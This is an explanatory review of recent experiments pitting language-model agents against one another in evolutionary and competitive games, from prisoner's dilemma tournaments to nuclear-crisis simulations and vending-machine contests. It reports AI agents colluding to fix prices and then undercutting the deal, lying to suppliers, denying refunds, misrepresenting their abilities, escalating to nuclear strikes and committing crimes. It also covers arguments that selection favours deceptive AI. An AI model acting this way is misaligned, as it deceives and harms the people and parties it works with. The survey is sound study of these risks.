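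GPT-5 Mini failed for another reason. In a game where half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, some of its strategies relied on a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The players couldn't communicate, so the other players didn't know about the rota, and these strategies then defected to punish them for not following it.

The older models also differed from the newer ones in ways besides age. The older models all had openly available weights, and Llama and Mistral were not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those two also failed to turn some of their ideas into working code, which probably left them with simpler strategies.

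The February version also simulates selection, as does a later one that tests only recent models and so can't compare generations. In the later version, simulated users choose a model and an attitude, "collective" or "selfish", and tend to copy users who earn more. After 2,000 generations the results were as follows, with efficiency running from 0 for the worst possible group outcome to 100 per cent for the best:

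| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was tested both here and in Zúñiga Bolívar's study. In the two-player game it was the most cooperative of four models, and its aggressive strategies rarely took over. In public goods groups of 64, users of its selfish strategies grew to 65 per cent of the population. Because both studies used the same model, a difference between model generations can't explain the contrast.

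The games themselves probably explain the disagreement. In a two-player match, retaliation falls entirely on the defector. In a public goods group of 64, a player who stops contributing lowers each other player's score by 2/64 of a point, about 0.03, whether or not that player had defected, so strategies like Tit for Tat have almost no power over a defector. In groups of four, the same withdrawal lowers each other player's score by half a point, and some groups consist entirely of cooperators, who then outscore the members of mixed groups. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the disagreement, but the contrast between groups of 4 and 64 in the same simulation points to group size.

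### Selection among labels

None of these experiments tests whether selection favors simple rules or run-time optimizers. In each of Vallinder and Hughes's runs, all agents use the same model. Payne and Alloui-Cros copy whole models, regardless of how they work internally. In the Moran processes, selection acts on attitudes. Willis and colleagues deliberately had agents draw a new strategy for each match, so that an unusually good strategy could not spread at the expense of others with the same attitude. A cooperative set may contain both plain Tit for Tat and programs that search for patterns in the opponent's moves, so a win for cooperation doesn't show which of them earned the points.

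The exception is Bayesian, a strategy in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments that was known to optimize at run time and competed against known heuristics. It had the largest population, alone or tied, at the end of three of seven runs. A more direct test would give copies of one model different instructions, telling some to follow a fixed rule and others to estimate the payoff of each move, and then apply selection to the instructions.

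### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did let selection act on instructions, though for a different purpose. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts (standing instructions), answer arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent starts with 1,000 units and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, it pays a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there is no fine, but the agent pays 1 unit for each token it writes (a short piece of text, often part of a word).

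Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt. Each is replaced by a new agent whose prompt is rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that rewrites the prompts is given no information about the market, and the agents receive no feedback and have no memory. In a control condition without payments, two randomly chosen agents are replaced each round.

To break even, an agent needs 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at most 100 tokens an answer in the second. The average agent started far from both, losing more than 200 units a round in either market. Averages over ten runs of each condition were:

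| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens greatly reduced accuracy, because Claude gets these sums right mainly when it writes out the working, and the market did not reward correct answers. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with this charge, everyone in the final population descended from a single founder.

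When Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control without selection, accuracy and answer length still rose, apparently because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. The rise wasn't statistically significant in ten runs, but because of it they could not attribute the longer answers in the market that fined errors to selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control for the donor game, so rewriting alone may explain some of the change they observed.

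The profitable prompts in these markets emerged through selection, as the parasites did in Tierra, without any agent working out how to make a profit. The result also shows that selection can remove calculation when it is expensive. But the calculation that agents lost here was the arithmetic customers had asked for, not a forecast of their own payoffs, and agents received full payment even for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens, which might preserve some of the calculation.

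### Whether competition favours selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems that behave selfishly. He used "selfish" in its biological sense, for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system wants anything. Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expected AI systems to meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and keep those that do well. He also expected companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems gave them an advantage, including systems that deceive people or gain power over them.

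Pilgrim and colleagues' token market fits this description best. Its agents survived by giving customers useless answers, though none had selfish aims. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and revised their own instructions. These agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result, but each adapted individually, without selection between them.

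In these games, selection favoured selfishness towards other agents in very short matches, in large groups, and sometimes when errors were frequent. It usually favoured cooperation in long two-player matches without errors. The simulations can't show which of these conditions real AI systems will face.

The experiments also leave out the people in Hendrycks's argument. Agents that cooperate with one another may still harm humans, for example by fixing prices, and Vallinder and Hughes give this as a reason not to want cooperation in every setting. The customers in the token market could not refuse to pay for wrong answers, though many real customers would. Where people can check the work and choose which systems to copy, selection looks more like breeding. The philosopher Maarten Boudry titled his 2026 reply to a related warning about evolving AI "Domesticated, not feral". The experiments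 don't decide between these views, because the researchers set up the copying in every experiment.

The models in these studies were already behind the leading ones when the results appeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros used small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, and Pilgrim and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 while using the newer Claude Opus 5 to write their code. None of the studies tested the models described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, both published in September 2026. A more capable model might recognize opponents better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did with Grim Trigger, but that would not by itself make a group of 64 cooperate, because a self-interested player who understood the game perfectly would still have little reason to contribute.

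## Language-model contests without reproduction, 2025 to 2026

Most contests between language models end once the organizers have ranked the players, without copying the winners or removing the losers. The ranking shows which model selection would favour at first in that particular field, but not the eventual result, because the winner's opponents would change as the weaker ones became rarer. Always Defect declined in the ten-round example for this reason.

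These contests let models act in ways the prisoner's dilemma rules out. Depending on the contest, they can talk, form alliances, bluff, write programs or run businesses.

### An elimination game

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 games among 49 models, with rules inspired by the reality show *Survivor*. Seven models play in each game under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group, and then votes in secret to remove someone. The five removed players choose the winner from the last two, so a player who gets ahead by betraying others may need their votes at the end.

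Murphy estimates a skill $\lambda$ for each model, such that model *i*'s chance of winning a game is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where the sum covers all seven players. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by the same company's GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48 per cent of games. In the actual games it won 68 of 152, or 45 per cent, where an average player would win 14 per cent. Its lead is unlikely to be luck, since the estimates imply a 99.8 per cent probability that it is better than GPT-5.2.

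When the finalists came from different companies, models from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than other companies' models were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but the last three did not differ reliably from zero. The labels hid which company had made each player, so voters may have preferred arguments like the ones they would have made themselves. If so, they favoured their own side without the password that the Southampton programs needed.

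If winners left copies, this preference would help whichever company's models were already common. Suppose that one of two finalists is from OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models vote for it 65.7 per cent of the time while other models vote for each finalist equally often. The OpenAI finalist then wins 56 per cent of the time if one of the five voters is an OpenAI model, and 78 per cent if all five are. Murphy's formula can't represent this effect, because it gives a model the same skill whichever other models are playing. Murphy acknowledges that the voting results give reason to doubt the formula.

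OpenAI made eleven of the 49 models, so the preference may have helped its models a little. It probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 would have benefited equally.

Murphy prints parts of one game, in which two players, XTFR and ZJLW, agreed in the first round not to vote against each other and renewed the pact in the third. When only three players remained, XTFR voted to remove ZJLW. In its final speech, XTFR cited this vote as proof that it applied its rules even to its allies, but it lost to the other finalist, PXBB. The betrayal may not be why XTFR lost, since PXBB had also voted against ZJLW. Murphy leaves comparing playing styles to later work, so it is not yet clear how GPT-5.5 wins. The models received no reward for winning and might play differently if something were at stake.

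### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each player assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next action, and then chooses a public signal and an action, which don't have to match. The 30 possible actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each has a value that the players don't see. The value is 125 for hinting at nuclear weapons, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat against the opponent's cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

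The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points wins outright. Any action at or above the level of the first nuclear hint has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the player who took it learns that it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The results were as follows, with wins counted only in games between different models:

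| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Games reaching 450 | Games reaching 850 | Games reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side reached 450 on the scale in 95 per cent of games. Payne calls this nuclear use, but the count seems to include threats ranked above 450, so actual strikes may have been rarer. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a less extreme choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

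Escalation was so common partly because, under the rules, a cautious player loses territory whenever its opponent escalates further. Claude benefited from this in the games without deadlines. At low levels of escalation it nearly always did what it had signalled, but its more aggressive actions went beyond its signals 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. All six of its wins came in deadline games, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its twelve games. The difference is probably real, although the sample is small.

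In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but took only conventional action. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation but leaves open whether it planned this.

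### Whether GPT-5.2 was inconsistent

A player with one fixed goal can choose to wait early in a game and escalate near the end. Suppose a losing player values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and all-out nuclear war at −3. If escalating leads to victory 60 per cent of the time, defeat 30 per cent and war 10 per cent, it is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the player has a 40 per cent chance of winning by waiting, then waiting is worth 0.4 and the player should wait. Close to a deadline, that chance might be only 5 per cent, so waiting would be worth 0.05 and the same player should escalate.

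But time alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour well, because the games without deadlines also had a known last turn, turn 40. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory for all 40 turns, yet neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In another game, against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 40 and still listed avoiding nuclear use among its aims. A late escalation can reverse a large deficit, as it did in one deadline game where Claude led by almost 4 points on turn 11 of 12 before GPT-5.2 escalated and won outright.

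The deadline games also described defeat differently. In one scenario it meant the destruction of the government, and in another the players read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required nuclear action. Higher stakes can justify escalation even without a deadline. If defeat is worth −2 instead of 0 in the example above, escalating is worth −0.3, while waiting, with a 40 per cent chance of recovery, is worth −0.8.

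Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Two of the deadline scenarios, about mineral rights and a disputed territory, had less extreme stakes, and GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in them by escalating to between 450 and 950. This is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered, but to settle the question, Payne would have to run the same scenario with and without its deadline.

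GPT-5.2 could therefore have been pursuing the same goal before and after its switch. The model also never chose all-out war in either kind of game, as would be expected if it placed a very low value on that outcome. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

There is better evidence that GPT-5.2 failed to act on what it worked out. In the games without deadlines, it wrote that it was aware of its situation but hadn't turned this into corrective action, and then continued as before. Its forecasts were almost as accurate as Claude's, with an average error of 97 points compared with Claude's 85. All three models had to forecast before acting, as a run-time optimizer does, but this did not ensure that they chose the action with the best predicted result.

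### Programs that models write

Between Axelrod's two tournaments, entrants studied the results and wrote new programs. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had language models do much the same. Eight models wrote programs for six games, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. In each tournament, two models competed for 15 rounds. Before each round, both could revise their programs in up to 30 steps, using detailed logs of earlier rounds. Between rounds, a model kept only what it had saved in its files.

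The researchers ran 1,680 tournaments and rated the models on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing. These are the overall ratings and those for two of the games:

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
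| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 overall by a small margin, equivalent to winning about 54 per cent of the tournaments between them. GPT-5 Mini came last in Core War but second in poker.

Most models deployed changes without testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56 per cent of rounds and GPT-5 in 50 per cent, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one round in five. In most rounds, every model except the two Claude models also made changes that neither the logs nor any test supported. GPT-5 made these judgments, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. In *Digital Red Queen*, by contrast, the simulator tested each new Core War program and kept it only if it did well. Such selection can use a model's good ideas even when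 the model can't tell which ones are good.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt poorly after a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Part of this drop arises because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. If Claude won 95 per cent of rounds against half of its opponents and 47 per cent against the rest, it would win 71 per cent overall but only 51 per cent after a loss, even if losing had no effect on how it played. The observed drop may therefore overstate how poorly models adapt.

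In a separate Core War experiment, three of the models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99 per cent of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in only 13 per cent of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Each pair played ten tournaments, so these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the opponent's code helped.

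Human experts were still well ahead of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win any rounds against a program written by an expert. Models also played against a ranked series of 264 human-written programs in Core War and another of 58 in a robot combat game, and none reached the end of either series.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run simulated vending machine businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model manages a business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could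 make about $63,000.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, so they can compete on price or agree not to. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. In a mid-2026 contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

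This is close to a prisoner's dilemma with three players. If customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices match, a seller who keeps the agreement earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent earns 64 cents a bottle on every sale, almost three times as much in total, until the others cut their prices too.

Sol's betrayal did not bring it first place. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This result doesn't prove that the betrayal made Sol lose, since final balances also depend on buying, stocking and handling refunds.

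The less honest player also lost in an earlier Arena result, but this account comes from an interested party. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs, said GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

### Simulated towns

The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days each, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. The contest drew headlines in May 2026 but had no winner. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* says that each town had ten agents and laws against theft and destroying property. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. Fortune's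 headline called Claude the safest.

Each town was run only once, so these results can't separate a model's character from chance. The ten agents in a town aren't ten independent tests, because one early theft could set off retaliation among all of them. Pajiba notes that the study was not peer reviewed and that the towns' only goal was to last as long as possible. Emergence AI sells AI systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the attention. In *Emergence World*, the company describes the project as a simulation platform, not a benchmark.

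### Whether one style or one model keeps winning

Neither aggression nor caution won consistently. In the nuclear games, steady escalation won when there was no deadline, but with a deadline, players often won by holding back until late. However, the rules of those games gave territory to whichever side escalated further. In the vending contest, the player that broke the price agreement finished behind another player. In *CodeClash*, o3 typically changed about 50 lines of code a round and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 400. The researchers found no link between such habits and winning.

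A model's rank in one game only partly carries over to other games. *CodeClash* allows the best comparison, because the same eight models played all six games. The rank correlation between two games, calculated from the published ratings, averages about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It is lowest between Core War and poker, at about 0.2. The same three models finished in the top four in every game, and each won at least one.

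Comparing results across contests is harder because few models entered more than one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished ahead of o3 in *CodeClash* but behind it in *Agent Island*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished behind both models in each contest. GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in *Agent Island* and, if Altman's account is right, in Vending-Bench Arena.

### Changing the prompt

A model's instructions can determine whose side it takes. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), twelve agents from several model families vote on whom to remove, and some are given false information about which family they belong to. In one example, a GPT model told it is Google's Gemma proposes removing an agent from the GPT side. In *Agent Island*, OpenAI's models favoured their own company's finalists without any label. The two results are compatible if a shared style creates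 a mild preference that an explicit label can override.

The GPT model behaved as a coherent player would if its aim were to help whatever team it was assigned, just as a footballer plays against a former club after a transfer. The false label changed the model's information about the game, and Payne's scenarios changed the stakes. Either change could give a coherent player a good reason to act differently.

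A test of coherence would have to change the wording but keep the game the same. In Payne's simulation, an experimenter could rename the two states, list the 30 actions in a different order or describe the same stakes in other words. A coherent player that understood both versions would choose differently only if it was indifferent between the two choices. Because models choose partly at random, the experimenter would need many runs of each version to tell a real change from chance.

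Existing checks vary other things. Payne had the models play both sides, and their styles persisted, but the two sides had different forces and leaders. Yang and colleagues gave three models a different set of programming tools, and each model's position in the series of human-written opponents changed by at most two places. This suggests their ability is stable, but a model can make contradictory choices under two prompts and still score equally well.
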